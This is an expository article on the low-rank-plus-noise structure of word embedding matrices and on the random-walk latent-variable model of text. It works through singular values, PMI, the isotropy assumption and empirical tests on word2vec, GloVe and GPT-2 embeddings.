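# Low-rank-plus-noise structure in pretrained word embeddings and the latent-variable model used to explain it

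## What it means for an embedding matrix to be low rank plus noise

A word embedding is a list of numbers, usually a few hundred, that represents a word. Software learns these lists from large amounts of text, and words used in similar ways end up with similar lists. The embedding matrix is a table of these lists, with one row for each word in the vocabulary. A language model begins by looking up rows in such a table.

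Researchers often describe a trained embedding matrix as "low rank plus noise", meaning that a few strong patterns run through the whole matrix and the rest looks random. They sometimes explain this structure with the random-walk model of text, which Arora, Li and colleagues proposed in *RAND-WALK* (2015). In that model, a hidden topic drifts slowly through a text, and at each step the current topic makes some words more likely than others. Checking whether the description fits, and whether the model explains it, takes a little linear algebra and requires specifying which matrix is meant.

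### Word vectors and token vectors

Linguists noticed in the 1950s that words with similar meanings tend to appear in similar contexts. *Speech and Language Processing* (Jurafsky and Martin, 2025) starts with the simplest way to use this, which is to count how often each word in a corpus appears within, say, four words of every other word. These counts form a V × V co-occurrence matrix, where V is the vocabulary size. Most of its entries are zero. In the book's counts from Wikipedia, *pie* occurs near *cherry* 442 times and near *digital* 5 times.

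The word2vec software of 2013 replaces each long row of counts with a short vector of d numbers, with d between 50 and 1,000. Its skip-gram algorithm trains a classifier to predict whether one word occurs near another. The prediction depends on the inner product of the two words' vectors (the sum of the products of matching entries). Training raises the inner product for pairs that do occur together and lowers it for randomly chosen pairs. After training, users need only the vectors, not the predictions. Skip-gram learns two tables of vectors, one for words as targets and one for words as context, and users either keep the target table or add the two together. GloVe, from 2014, fits its vectors to co-occurrence statistics for the whole corpus. Both methods give each word one fixed vector, whatever sentence it appears in.

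GPT-2, a language model that OpenAI released in 2019, has a table of the same kind, with one row per token. A token may be a whole word or part of one, and it includes any leading space, so *Hello* at the start of a text and *Hello* after a space have separate rows. The smallest version of the model has 50,257 tokens and 768 numbers per token, which are the default settings in Hugging Face's *GPT-2* documentation.

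The model also needs a table of vectors, one per token, at its output. To predict the next token, it takes the inner product of its final internal state with each vector, which gives a score for every token in the vocabulary. GPT-2 uses the same table for input and output, a practice called weight tying, which Press and Wolf recommended in *Using the Output Embedding to Improve Language Models* (2016). Loading the model confirms this. In Calvin University's teaching notebook *Demo of Logits and Embeddings from a Language Model*, the input and output tables have the same shape and contents.

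GPT-2 uses a single tied table for both input and output, but many larger recent models, including Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3, keep separate tables, and what holds for GPT-2's table may not hold for their input tables. *Weight Tying Biases Token Embeddings Towards the Output Space* (Lopardo, Harish and colleagues, 2026) compared the table from a tied version of OLMo-1B, an open language model, with the two tables from an untied version. After fitting a linear map between the tables, it measured the average cosine similarity between matching tokens, which is 1 for vectors that point the same way and 0 for vectors at right angles. The similarity was 0.72 for the output table and 0.53 for the input table, so a tied table looks mostly like a table for predicting tokens. The two versions had somewhat different training data, so the comparison is not perfectly clean, but a second pair of models gave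 the same ordering.

### Singular values, centring and rank

An invented table with V = 4 words and d = 3 columns is enough to show all the quantities that matter.

| Word | Row before centring | Row after centring |
|---|---|---|
| cherry | (3, 6, 1) | (3, 1, 1) |
| strawberry | (3, 4, −1) | (3, −1, −1) |
| digital | (−3, 6, −1) | (−3, 1, −1) |
| information | (−3, 4, 1) | (−3, −1, 1) |

The average of the four original rows is (0, 5, 0). Centring means subtracting this average from every row, which gives the right-hand column.

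The singular values of the centred table measure how far the words spread along different directions in the three-dimensional space. Along the first axis, the centred words sit at 3, 3, −3 and −3. The squares of these positions add up to 36, so the first singular value is the square root of 36, which is 6. Along the second and third axes, the positions are all 1 or −1, so the other two singular values are both 2. The list of singular values from largest to smallest, here 6, 2 and 2, is the table's spectrum. In a real table, the important directions do not line up with the columns, so the computer has to find them. It first finds the direction with the greatest spread, then repeatedly finds the direction with the greatest spread at right angles to all those already found, until it has d directions.

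The d × d matrix EᵀE gives the same information, where E is the table and Eᵀ is its transpose, the table with rows and columns swapped. Its eigenvalues are the squares of the singular values, here 36, 4 and 4. (Multiplying certain vectors by a matrix only rescales them, and the eigenvalues are the scaling factors.) If the table is centred, dividing these eigenvalues by V gives the eigenvalues of the covariance matrix, here 9, 1 and 1. Each one is the variance of the word vectors along one direction. Papers on this subject switch between singular values and covariance eigenvalues without much warning.

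Without centring, the rows have singular values of about 10.2, 6 and 2. The new, largest value is the square root of 104, and 100 of that 104 comes from the average vector. It mostly reflects that all four words lie far from the origin on the same side, and it carries almost no information about how the words differ. An analyst who forgot to centre would find two large singular values in this table where there should be one. This problem arises in practice, since Mu and Viswanath (2017), in *ALL-BUT-THE-TOP*, found a sizeable average vector in every set of word vectors they examined.

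The rank of a matrix is the number of its nonzero singular values. The centred table has rank 3, the maximum for a matrix with three columns. Trained embedding matrices also tend to have the maximum rank for their number of columns, so "low rank" describes only one part of E.

### The claim as an equation

The claim is that

E = S + N,

where S, the signal, has some rank r far below d, and N is noise. In the toy table S has the rows (3, 0, 0), (3, 0, 0), (−3, 0, 0) and (−3, 0, 0). All of these lie on a single line, so r = 1, and position on that line separates the fruit from the computing words. N consists of the leftover ones and minus ones. Seddik (2026), in *How Does Attention Help?*, adopts this same arrangement as the starting point for a theory of how language models combine word vectors: half the vocabulary gets a fixed vector μ, the other half gets −μ, and every word then receives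 its own random noise.

If a real embedding matrix is low rank plus noise, a plot of its 768 singular values from largest to smallest shows the first r values well above the rest. The plot then drops clearly to a long, shallow slope, called the bulk, which contains nearly all the other values. A value above the bulk's upper edge is an outlier and corresponds to a dominant direction, along which the word vectors vary far more than along most others.

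The singular values in the bulk should differ somewhat. The toy noise gave 2 and 2, but random noise with equal variance in every direction gives slightly unequal values by chance. In a large table, almost all of these values fall within a band that theory can calculate, which makes the claim testable. A curve that fell smoothly from the first value to the last, with no gap or edge, would be evidence against the claim. One could still cut it somewhere and call the left-hand part "signal", but the data would not determine r.

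"Noise" here means variation that looks like the outcome of independent random draws. The bulk may still be useful or meaningful, because a spectrum measures only how much the vectors vary in each direction, not what that variation represents.

### Co-occurrence and PMI

The other matrix in this story comes from counts. Raw counts favour common words, since *the* occurs near everything. Pointwise mutual information, or PMI, corrects for this by comparing how often two words occur together with how often they would do so by chance:

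PMI(w, w′) = log [ p(w, w′) / ( p(w) p(w′) ) ].

Here p(w, w′) is the probability that the two words appear together in a window, and p(w) and p(w′) are the probabilities that each word appears at all.

An earlier draft chapter of the Jurafsky and Martin textbook, *Vector Semantics and Embeddings*, works through the pair *information* and *data*, treating a small extract of the Wikipedia counts as the whole corpus. The extract contains 11,716 co-occurrences. *Information* appears in 7,703 of them, *data* in 5,673, and both in 3,982. The observed probability of the pair is 3,982 / 11,716, or 0.340. If the words occurred independently, it would be 0.6575 × 0.4842, or 0.318. The ratio of the observed probability to the expected one is 1.07, and its base-2 logarithm is only about 0.09.

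*Cherry* and *pie* occur together only 442 times, about a ninth as often. But *cherry* has a total of just 486 and *pie* of 512, so they occur together about 21 times as often as chance would predict, which gives a PMI of 4.38. *Cherry* and *computer* co-occur twice, far less often than chance would predict, and their PMI is −6.7. *Strawberry* and *computer* never co-occur in the extract, so their PMI is the logarithm of zero, or minus infinity. This is one reason many people first replace negative values with zero. Changing the base of the logarithm multiplies every entry by the same constant, so it doesn't affect the rank.

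Computing the PMI of every pair gives a matrix with V rows and V columns, as large as the matrix of counts.

### Two claims about two matrices

People use the words "low rank" for both of the following, and the two are easy to confuse.

The PMI claim is that the V-by-V matrix of PMI values is close to a matrix of rank d, with d much smaller than V. This means that the inner products of word vectors with, say, 300 numbers each can roughly reproduce the PMI between tens of thousands of words. Arora and colleagues took this as a known empirical fact and built the random-walk model to provide the missing theoretical explanation.

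**The embedding claim** is that the V-by-d embedding matrix has the low-rank-plus-noise form in the equation above, with a few dominant directions whose singular values lie above the bulk of the others.

A piece of algebra connects them. The inner products of all pairs of word vectors form the matrix EEᵀ, which has V rows and V columns. For the centred toy table it is:

| | cherry | strawberry | digital | information |
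|---|---|---|---|---|
| cherry | 11 | 7 | −9 | −9 |
| strawberry | 7 | 11 | −9 | −9 |
| digital | −9 | −9 | 11 | 7 |
| information | −9 | −9 | 7 | 11 |

The eigenvalues of EEᵀ are 36, 4, 4 and 0. Apart from the extra zero, these are the eigenvalues of EᵀE. The two matrices have the same non-zero eigenvalues for any E. Suppose EᵀEx = λx, where x and λ are both non-zero. Multiplying both sides by E gives EEᵀ(Ex) = λ(Ex). Ex cannot be zero, since λx would then be zero too, so λ is also an eigenvalue of EEᵀ, with eigenvector Ex. The same argument with E and Eᵀ swapped proves the converse. We can therefore find the non-zero eigenvalues from whichever matrix is smaller. For GPT-2 that is EᵀE, which has fewer than 600,000 entries, while EEᵀ would have about 2.5 billion.

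The PMI claim and the embedding claim are different, although the identity connects them. The rank of EEᵀ is at most d for any set of vectors. Changing every 3 in the centred table to a 1 makes the singular values 2, 2 and 2. The table is then isotropic, meaning that the words vary equally in all directions, but EEᵀ still has rank 3, with eigenvalues 4, 4, 4 and 0. A PMI matrix that matched these inner products would satisfy the PMI claim exactly, but the embedding claim would be false because no direction dominates.

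If the inner products of a set of vectors reproduce PMI up to a constant factor, then any dominant directions in those vectors must also appear as a few large eigenvalues in the PMI matrix. This holds only for unmodified vectors, because centring changes their inner products. In the toy table, centring changes the inner product of *cherry* and *digital* from 26 to −9. The low-rank-plus-noise claim about embeddings is normally about centred vectors, but the relation that Arora and colleagues derive is about uncentred ones.

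Seddik confuses the two claims in a May 2026 paper, writing that "pretrained word embeddings exhibit a low-rank-plus-noise structure" and citing Arora and colleagues, who derive this structure for the PMI matrix. They originally assumed that the word vectors themselves are isotropic, with no preferred direction in space, which points against such structure in the embedding matrix. The citation is therefore poor support for the embedding claim, but the claim may still be true. Seddik also tests it directly on GPT-2's embedding table, and Mu and Viswanath had already reported dominant directions in word2vec and GloVe vectors and remarked that this contradicts the isotropy assumption.

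Someone who wants to check the matter properly has to answer these questions, roughly in this order:

1. What does the random-walk model predict about PMI, and what does it assume about the word vectors?
2. Do trained word vectors satisfy that assumption?
3. If they do not, can the model allow dominant directions and still account for PMI?
4. Which table in GPT-2 is under test, and how much of its spectrum comes from the average vector?
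5. After centring, how does the spectrum compare with that of pure noise, and with what kind of noise?
6. How many singular values stand above the bulk, and does the number depend on the method of counting?
7. What do the dominant directions represent, and is the bulk really noise?
8. Could something other than a drifting topic produce the same spectrum?

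## What the random-walk model of text predicts

The random-walk model describes how text is generated, and it is simple enough that one can derive how often any two words should occur together. Arora and colleagues' main result, which also appears in the journal version, *A Latent Variable Model Approach to PMI-based Word Embeddings* (2016), is that the PMI of two words is roughly the inner product of their vectors divided by d. The derivation assumes isotropy.

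### How the model generates text

Every word w has a fixed vector v_w of d numbers. Each position in the text also has a discourse vector c of length 1 in the same d-dimensional space. Its direction represents what the text is about at that point. Statisticians call the word vectors and the discourse vector latent variables because they can't be observed directly in the text.

The discourse vector sets the odds of the next word:

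Pr(w | c) = exp(⟨v_w, c⟩) / Z_c.

The angle brackets denote the inner product, so words whose vectors point the same way as the discourse vector get high scores. Z_c is the partition function, the sum of exp(⟨v_u, c⟩) over every word u in the vocabulary. Dividing by it makes the probabilities add up to 1. Suppose the vocabulary had only three words and, in a text about baking, *pie* scored 2, *cherry* 1 and *computer* −1. The exponentials are 7.39, 2.72 and 0.37, their sum Z_c is 10.48, and the probabilities are about 71%, 26% and 3.5%.

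After each word, the discourse vector takes a random step of length at most ε₂/√d, where ε₂ is small. With d = 300 and ε₂ = 0.1, the step is under 0.006, or about a third of a degree, so neighbouring words come from almost the same topic. Over a long text, the discourse vector visits every direction equally often. Occasional large jumps are acceptable because they separate very few pairs of neighbouring words.

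Once the discourse vector is fixed, the model draws each word independently of the others. It therefore has no grammar, and word order within a short stretch of text makes no difference. To address this, *Understanding Composition of Word Embeddings via Tensor Decomposition* (Frandsen and Ge, 2019) adds to the model a direct link between the two words of a phrase, such as an adjective and its noun.

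### The assumption about word vectors

Arora and colleagues also specify where the word vectors come from. Each one is an independent random draw of the form

v = s · g,

where g is a spherical Gaussian vector, meaning that its d entries are independent normal variables with mean 0 and variance 1. The scale s is a random number that differs from word to word. Its average is a constant of ordinary size, and it never exceeds a cap κ, for which they suggest a value like 5. In Bayesian terms this is the prior on the word vectors.

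The length of g is close to √d, which is 17.3 for 300 dimensions, so a word's vector is about s√d long. Its direction is completely random. For any given discourse vector, the score of a word with scale s is normally distributed with mean 0 and standard deviation s. If s were typically much larger than 1, the topic would almost determine the next word, and if s were much smaller, it would hardly affect the choice. The scale has to vary because some words are far more common than others.

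The cap on s also explains the √d in the step length. No word vector is much longer than κ√d, so a step of ε₂/√d changes a word's score by at most about κε₂.

### From the walk to PMI

Take two neighbouring words w and w′, generated under discourse vectors c and c′. The probability of the pair is the average, over all the places where the walk could be, of

[ exp(⟨v_w, c⟩) / Z_c ] × [ exp(⟨v_w′, c′⟩) / Z_c′ ].

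This average is hard to calculate because each partition function Z_c is a sum over the whole vocabulary and depends on the discourse vector c. The paper's central lemma is that Z_c is nearly constant under the prior. There is a constant Z such that Z_c lies between (1 − ε_z)Z and (1 + ε_z)Z for all but a tiny fraction of discourse vectors, where ε_z is of order 1/√V, ignoring logarithmic factors.

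We can see why by holding c fixed and treating the word vectors as random. If X is normal with mean 0 and variance σ², the average of exp(X) is exp(σ²/2). A word with scale s therefore contributes exp(s²/2) to the partition function on average, whichever way c points. This step requires the word vectors to be isotropic. If they varied more along one direction than the others, topics along that direction would have larger partition functions.

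The actual sum differs from its average by chance, but it has V independent terms, so the relative deviation shrinks like 1/√V. Exponentials of normal variables are occasionally very large, so the usual bounds don't apply directly. The proof therefore sets aside the rare cases in which a score exceeds half of log V. The remaining terms are at most √V, so Bernstein's inequality, a standard bound for sums of bounded random variables, applies to their sum.

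The constants hidden in "of order 1/√V" grow quickly with s. If all words have the same scale, the typical relative deviation is √(exp(s²) − 1) / √V. For the 68,430 words in the experiments of Arora and colleagues, this deviation is 0.5% when s = 1, 2.8% when s = 2 and 34% when s = 3. The lemma is about very large vocabularies, and its accuracy for a real one depends heavily on the scales.

In *Further results on latent discourse models and word embeddings*, Khalife, Gonçalves and colleagues (2021) proved that the partition function is also nearly constant for word vectors spread evenly through a cube centred on the origin, though a small variation remains even as the vocabulary grows. A nearly constant partition function is therefore weak evidence for the Gaussian prior, because other symmetrical arrangements of vectors produce one too.

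Replacing both partition functions by Z turns the pair's probability into 1/Z² times the average of exp(⟨v_w, c⟩ + ⟨v_w′, c′⟩). A separate bound shows that the few exceptional discourse vectors contribute almost nothing. Since c′ is close to c, replacing it by c changes the average by a factor of only 1 ± O(ε₂), and the expression to average becomes exp(⟨v_w + v_w′, c⟩).

What remains is the average of exp(⟨u, c⟩) for a fixed vector u and a random direction c. The d squared entries of c add up to 1, so each averages 1/d, and ⟨u, c⟩ is very nearly normal with mean 0 and variance ‖u‖²/d. The formula for the average of exp(X) now applies a second time and gives exp(‖u‖²/2d), with a relative error of order 1/d. Setting u to v_w + v_w′ for a pair, or to v_w for a single word, and taking logarithms gives the theorem:

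log p(w, w′) = ‖v_w + v_w′‖² / 2d − 2 log Z ± ε

log p(w) = ‖v_w‖² / 2d − log Z ± ε.

The error ε combines the variation of the partition function, the step length and the normal approximation, so it is of order ε_z + ε₂ + 1/d. PMI is log p(w, w′) − log p(w) − log p(w′). In this subtraction log Z cancels, and so do the squared lengths, because ‖v_w + v_w′‖² = ‖v_w‖² + ‖v_w′‖² + 2⟨v_w, v_w′⟩. Only the inner product is left:

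PMI(w, w′) = ⟨v_w, v_w′⟩ / d ± O(ε).

This formula is for adjacent words. Counting pairs anywhere within a window of q words adds the constant log(q(q − 1)/2) to every PMI, since the pair can occupy that many positions. Dividing the counts by the total number of pairs removes the constant.

### A worked example

If two words both have s = 2 and their vectors have a cosine of 0.5, each vector has length 2√d, and their inner product is 2√d × 2√d × 0.5 = 2d. Dividing by d gives a PMI of 2. PMI uses natural logarithms here, so the words co-occur e², or about 7.4, times as often as they would by chance.

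| Scales of the two words | Cosine | PMI | Co-occurrence relative to chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 and 2 | 0.5 | 2 | 7.4 times |
| 2 and 1 | 0.5 | 1 | 2.7 times |
| 1 and 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1.6 times |
| 2 and 2 | 0 | 0 | 1 times |
| 2 and 2 | −0.5 | −2 | 0.14 times |

The length of a word's vector also determines how common the word is. Its frequency is proportional to e^(s²/2), where s²/2 is the squared length divided by 2d. This exponent is 2 for a word with s = 2 and 0.5 for a word with s = 1, so the first word is e^1.5, or about 4.5, times as frequent. If one word had s = 4 and the other 68,429 had s = 1, it would make up 2.6% of the text, which is reasonable for a very common word. With s = 5 it would make up about 70%, so even a cap of 5 is too high for a vocabulary of this size.

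The prior would also practically never produce a cosine of 0.5. Two random directions in 300 dimensions have a cosine of about 0, with a standard deviation of 1/√300, or 0.058. The 2.3 billion pairs that 68,430 words can form should not include even one with a cosine as high as 0.5. Two words with s = 2 would typically have a PMI within 0.23 of zero, so almost every pair would co-occur at close to the chance rate. Real text has many pairs, such as *cherry* and *pie*, that co-occur far more often than chance, so the prior cannot be right in detail.

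Arora and colleagues anticipated this objection and offered two weaker conditions in place of the prior. The partition function must be nearly constant for almost all discourse vectors, and the singular values of the embedding matrix must resemble those of a random matrix, in a sense defined precisely in their theorem on analogies. Both conditions allow related words to cluster. The derivation of the PMI formula uses only the condition on the partition function, the cap on the vectors' lengths, and the assumptions about the walk.

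### Why the formula fits PMI less well

The theorem gives errors of the same order for log p(w, w′) and PMI, but the two quantities differ greatly in size. For two unrelated words with s = 2, the term ‖v_w + v_w′‖²/2d is about 4, while ⟨v_w, v_w′⟩/d is typically about 0.23. An error of 0.1 is therefore 2.5% of the first term and over 40% of the second. Taking PMI removes the large, predictable part of the log probability, which comes from the words' frequencies, but does not remove the error.

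Arora and colleagues found the same imbalance when they trained vectors on English Wikipedia, a corpus of about 3 billion tokens. They kept words that appeared at least 1,000 times and counted co-occurrences up to 10 tokens away on each side. They derived two training objectives from the theorem. The squared-norm objective fits ‖v_w + v_w′‖² to the logarithm of the co-occurrence count and had an average error of 5% per term. The PMI objective fits ⟨v_w, v_w′⟩ to the PMI and had an average error of 17%. Both averages weight frequent pairs more heavily.

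The squared-norm objective comes from asking which vectors make the observed counts most probable. Let X be a pair's observed count and Δ the logarithm of the expected count divided by X. Expected and observed counts have the same total, so to a good approximation maximising the likelihood amounts to minimising the sum of XΔ² over all pairs. After rescaling the vectors to absorb the factor 2d, this is the sum of

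X · ( log X − ‖v_w + v_w′‖² − C )²,

where C is a constant to be fitted. The factor X gives frequent pairs more influence, which makes sense because their counts are more reliable. In practice Arora and colleagues capped this factor at a constant such as 100, perhaps because very frequent words like *the* do not fit the model.

The GloVe objective looks almost the same, but it fits log X to ⟨v_w, v_w′⟩ plus a bias, a separate adjustable number for each word. Expanding ‖v_w + v_w′‖² gives an inner product plus the squared length of each vector, so under this model the biases are squared lengths. Both the biases and the weighting, which GloVe's designers had found by trial and error, follow from the model.

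The model also gives a reason why CBOW, the other training method in word2vec, predicts a word from the average of the vectors around it. If the discourse vector stays fixed over a few words and the partition function is constant, the most probable discourse vector points in the same direction as the sum of those words' vectors. CBOW's average also points in that direction, so it is an estimate of the current topic.

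### Levy and Goldberg's result for skip-gram

A link between word2vec and PMI was already known. Levy and Goldberg (2014), in *Neural Word Embedding as Implicit Matrix Factorization*, worked out what skip-gram's training would produce if nothing constrained the vectors. For every observed pair of a word and a context word, skip-gram draws k random context words as negative examples. Let A be the number of times a pair occurs in the corpus, B the number of times it should turn up among the negative examples, and x the inner product of the word's vector with the context word's vector. The pair's contribution to the objective is

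A log σ(x) + B log σ(−x), with σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e^−x).

Setting the derivative to zero gives Aσ(−x) = Bσ(x), and since σ(x)/σ(−x) = e^x, the best value is x = log(A/B). B is k times the number of co-occurrences that chance would predict, so

x = PMI(w, w′) − log k.

With five negative examples per pair, the shift log k is 1.6. The argument does not involve topics, a random walk or isotropy, but it requires that every inner product can take its best value independently of the others, which is possible only if the vectors have very many dimensions. When d is limited, skip-gram cannot fit every pair exactly, and it fits frequent pairs most closely.

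Levy and Goldberg measured how far skip-gram's objective fell short of its best possible value on a Wikipedia corpus with a vocabulary of 189,533 words. With five negative examples, the shortfall was 39% at 100 dimensions, 36% at 500 and 7% at 1,000. With fifteen, it was between 6% and 8% at all three sizes. They identified the matrix that skip-gram approximates, but did not explain why a few hundred dimensions should be enough to approximate it.

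### What the model implies for the two spectra

Applying the PMI formula to every pair of words gives a V-by-V matrix equal to EEᵀ/d plus an error in each entry. Since EEᵀ has rank at most d, the model predicts that the PMI matrix is low-rank plus noise whenever d is much smaller than V. A longer window adds a constant to the entries, which raises the rank by at most one. Frandsen and Ge give a more exact condition for their extended version of the model, requiring V to be far above d log d and d to be far above log V. For 300 dimensions and 68,430 words, d log d is about 1,700 and log V is about 11.

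Under the Gaussian prior, if every word has s = 1, E is a table of independent random numbers, and its 300 singular values all lie between about √V − √d and √V + √d, or between 244 and 279. The largest is only 14% above the smallest. Letting s vary widens this band but creates no outliers, because s changes a vector's length but not its direction. In the equation E = S + N, the prior therefore makes S zero and E entirely noise. Centring hardly changes E, because the average of 68,430 such vectors has a length of about 0.066, compared with 17.3 for a typical word. Mu and Viswanath found sizeable average vectors, which are hard to reconcile with such a small average.

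EEᵀ and EᵀE have the same non-zero eigenvalues, so the prior also determines the shape of the PMI spectrum. EEᵀ/d would have 300 eigenvalues between about 199 and 259, and all the others would be zero. Low rank in this model means d eigenvalues of similar size followed by a sudden drop, with no small group clearly larger than the rest.

The theorem limits the size of the error in each entry but not the pattern of errors across the matrix, and the eigenvalues depend heavily on that pattern. Independent random errors of about 0.1 per entry would produce eigenvalues up to about 52, well below the plateau, but if every entry had the same error of 0.1, the result would be a single eigenvalue of 6,843, far above it. A large eigenvalue in a real PMI matrix would therefore not by itself refute the theorem, though the plateau should still appear below it.

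A more serious difficulty is that EEᵀ cannot have negative eigenvalues. *Analogies Explained* (Allen and Hospedales, 2019) points out that giving each word a single vector therefore rules out negative eigenvalues in the PMI matrix, but that the PMI matrices of typical corpora have them. In particular, the formula gives the PMI of a word with itself as ‖v_w‖²/d, which cannot be negative, so every word should occur near itself at least as often as expected by chance. A word that writers avoid repeating would be a counterexample. Skip-gram does not have this problem because it uses separate vectors for words and contexts.

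Khalife and colleagues took this objection further. They proved that the error in the PMI formula cannot be zero and that, under mild assumptions, it must be substantial for some pairs of words. In their experiments, the formula held at best for some ranges of co-occurrence. They conclude that either language does not follow the model or current training methods fail to find the vectors it describes. Their result means that the rank-d description of PMI is a loose approximation, but it does not contradict the theorem of Arora and colleagues, which allows for error.

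Low rank can also arise without a drifting topic. *On the Emergence of Linear Analogies in Word Embeddings* (2025) models each word as a combination of d yes-or-no attributes, with no random walk, and the logarithm of the resulting co-occurrence matrix has rank at most d + 1.

### Analogies and the noise-reduction theorem

Arora and colleagues also use isotropy to explain why word vectors can solve analogies. Given "man is to woman as king is to what?", a program computes v_king − v_man + v_woman and finds the nearest word, usually *queen*. This is surprising if inner products match PMI only to within 17%. The distance the program minimises contains six inner products, and the best answer is usually only slightly closer than the runner-up, so errors of that size should make the answer unreliable.

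The explanation starts from a property of text that GloVe's designers had suggested. Let p(χ | a) be the probability that a word χ occurs near a word a. The ratio p(χ | *king*)/p(χ | *queen*) is about 1 when χ is a neutral word like *food*, above 1 when it is *he*, and below 1 when it is *she*. The ratios are roughly the same when *man* and *woman* replace *king* and *queen*. For any pair a and b in the same relation, p(χ | a)/p(χ | b) equals a value that depends only on χ and the relation, multiplied by noise.

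By the main theorem, the logarithm of this ratio is ⟨v_χ, v_a − v_b⟩/d, up to a small error. Each word χ in the vocabulary therefore gives one linear equation for the difference v_a − v_b. Together they form the system

E(v_a − v_b) = d log ν + ζ,

where log ν is the list of V values for the relation and ζ is the list of V noise terms. There are 68,430 equations and only 300 unknowns, so this is a regression problem, and solving it by least squares averages out most of the noise. What remains is v_a − v_b = μ + a small error, where the direction μ is the same for every pair in the relation.

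The noise-reduction theorem puts a size on the remaining error. It assumes that no word vector is much longer than √d, and it places two conditions on the singular value decomposition of E:

- The smallest non-zero singular value is at least a constant c₁ times the quadratic mean of all the singular values (the square root of their average square).
- The noise has no special alignment with the left singular vectors, which are the d directions in V-dimensional space that correspond to the singular values.

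The condition on alignment means that only a fraction of about √(d/V) of the noise falls within the d-dimensional space that E can reach, and least squares discards the rest. Solving for v_a − v_b then divides the surviving noise by the singular values. Their quadratic mean is about √V, so the condition on the smallest one ensures that no part of the noise is divided by less than c₁√V. Ignoring constants, the noise ends up smaller by a factor of √d/V. The signal shrinks too, by a factor of √V, so relative to the signal the noise falls by

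√(d/V) = √(300 / 68,430) ≈ 0.066.

A relative error of 100% in the original equations would shrink to about 7%. However, Arora and colleagues found the constant c₁ to be about 1/3 for their own vectors, which triples the bound to about 20%. The formula still implies that a smaller d removes more noise, as long as the vectors can represent the relation at all.

Other researchers have explained analogies without assuming isotropy. Allen and Hospedales derive them from paraphrase, the idea that one word can stand in for a combination of others. *Towards Understanding Linear Word Analogies* (Ethayarajh, Duvenaud and Hirst, 2018) gives conditions on PMI under which an analogy holds exactly, assuming the vectors reproduce the co-occurrence statistics without error. Success on analogies is therefore poor evidence that word vectors are isotropic.

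The singular-value condition is also much weaker than the Gaussian prior, because it sets a minimum for the smallest singular value but no maximum for the largest. With d = 300 and c₁ = 1/3, a matrix could meet the condition with 299 singular values at the minimum and one at 16 times the quadratic mean. The estimate for relative error would then fail for some relations, because a signal along the direction of the largest singular value shrinks by far more than √V.

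## Testing the isotropy assumption on trained word vectors

Arora and colleagues tested the isotropy assumption on their own vectors and reported that it held. Mu and Viswanath later found a few dominant directions in those vectors and in every other set they examined. The two results are compatible because the original tests could hardly have detected such directions.

### The original tests

The random-walk vectors in these tests are the 300-dimensional ones that Arora and colleagues trained on Wikipedia with the squared-norm objective.

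To test whether the partition function is nearly constant, it was computed for discourse vectors pointing in 1,000 random directions. Each vector's length was set to 4 divided by the average length of a word vector. The length had to be chosen because doubling every discourse vector and halving every word vector leaves the model unchanged. Most of the computed values lay between 0.9 and 1.1 times their average.

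They then checked the singular values, which had a quadratic mean of 34.3 and a minimum of 11, a ratio of 3.1. The ratio was 1.4 for GloVe, 10.1 for CBOW and 3.1 for skip-gram. They considered all of these small enough to count as constants, as their noise-reduction theorem requires.

The main theorem also predicts that the logarithm of a word's frequency rises linearly with the squared length of its vector. The correlation was 0.75, so squared length accounts for a little over half of the variation in log frequency. The correlation was stronger among frequent words and much weaker for the other kinds of vectors. This is good evidence for the model's account of word frequency, but it does not test isotropy, because changing the vectors' directions would not change their lengths.

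An early version of the paper included a more direct test. For each of 1,000 randomly chosen words, Arora and colleagues measured how much the vocabulary's vectors vary along that word's direction by averaging their squared inner products with it. Most of these averages were between 0.5 and 1.5 times their overall mean.

### Dominant directions in the same vectors

In every set of vectors that Mu and Viswanath tested, the average vector was between a sixth and a half as long as a typical word vector. In the random-walk vectors, which they obtained from Arora and colleagues, the average vector had length 0.70 and a typical word vector had length 2.27, a ratio of 0.31. For 68,430 independent draws from the Gaussian prior, the ratio would be about 0.004.

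Centring did not make the vectors isotropic. The singular values of the centred tables fell steeply at first and then levelled off. About 10 of the 300 directions had noticeably larger values than the rest.

The top two directions are related to word frequency. When Mu and Viswanath plotted words along them, frequent and rare words fell in visibly different regions. The random-walk model doesn't account for this, since it relates frequency only to a vector's length and treats its direction as random.

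In *Semantic burstiness across principal directions of textual variation* (2026), the first principal direction of the GloVe vectors for the words of *War and Peace* has rare names such as *gerasim* and *andreevich* at one end and common words such as *any*, *than* and *its* at the other. The same contrast appeared in all four texts in the study, so it comes from the GloVe vectors rather than the novel.

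In *On Dimensional Linguistic Properties of the Word Embedding Space*, Raunak, Gupta and colleagues (2019) measured the spectrum more coarsely, dividing the 300 principal directions into three groups of 100 and adding up the variance in each. Besides GloVe and word2vec, they included fastText, which builds word vectors partly from fragments of words.

| Vectors | Top 100 directions | Middle 100 | Bottom 100 |
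|---|---|---|---|
| GloVe | 53% | 37% | 10% |
| word2vec | 63% | 22% | 15% |
| fastText | 75% | 16% | 9% |

Isotropic vectors would have about a third of their variance in each group. In GloVe, the middle group has nearly four times the variance of the bottom group. A few dominant directions could explain a large share for the top group, but not this difference. The remaining directions therefore also have unequal variance, and a model that treats them as equal-variance noise may not fit.

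Dominant directions also appear in newer embeddings. *Kronecker Embeddings* (2026) extended the measurements to six recent large language models and found that OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B had about 60 times as much anisotropy (departure from isotropy) as the next most anisotropic model.

### Why the original tests did not reveal them

In an appendix, Mu and Viswanath point out that the singular-value test compares the quadratic mean of the singular values with the smallest one, but isotropy depends on the ratio of the largest to the smallest. Arora and colleagues did not report the largest.

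We can work out a lower limit for it from the figures in the two papers. Let μ be the average vector and u the direction in which it points. The positions of the words along u have an average of 0.70, so their squares have an average of at least 0.70², or 0.49. The sum of the squares over all 68,430 words is then at least 33,500. The largest singular value is the square root of the largest such sum in any direction, so

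largest singular value ≥ 0.70 × √68,430 ≈ 183.

This is more than five times the quadratic mean of 34.3. The direction of the average vector accounts for at least 9.5% of the table's total squared length, compared with 0.33% for each direction in an isotropic table.

The calculation assumes that the two papers measured the same vectors at the same scale. If they did, the quadratic mean of the singular values should equal the typical length of a word vector times √(V/d). That product is 2.27 × √(68,430/300) = 34.3, which matches the quadratic mean.

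Even the ratio Arora and colleagues reported, 3.1, is far from what pure noise would give, although it satisfies the noise-reduction theorem. For a Gaussian table of this shape, the quadratic mean is 262 and the minimum is about 244, a ratio of 1.07.

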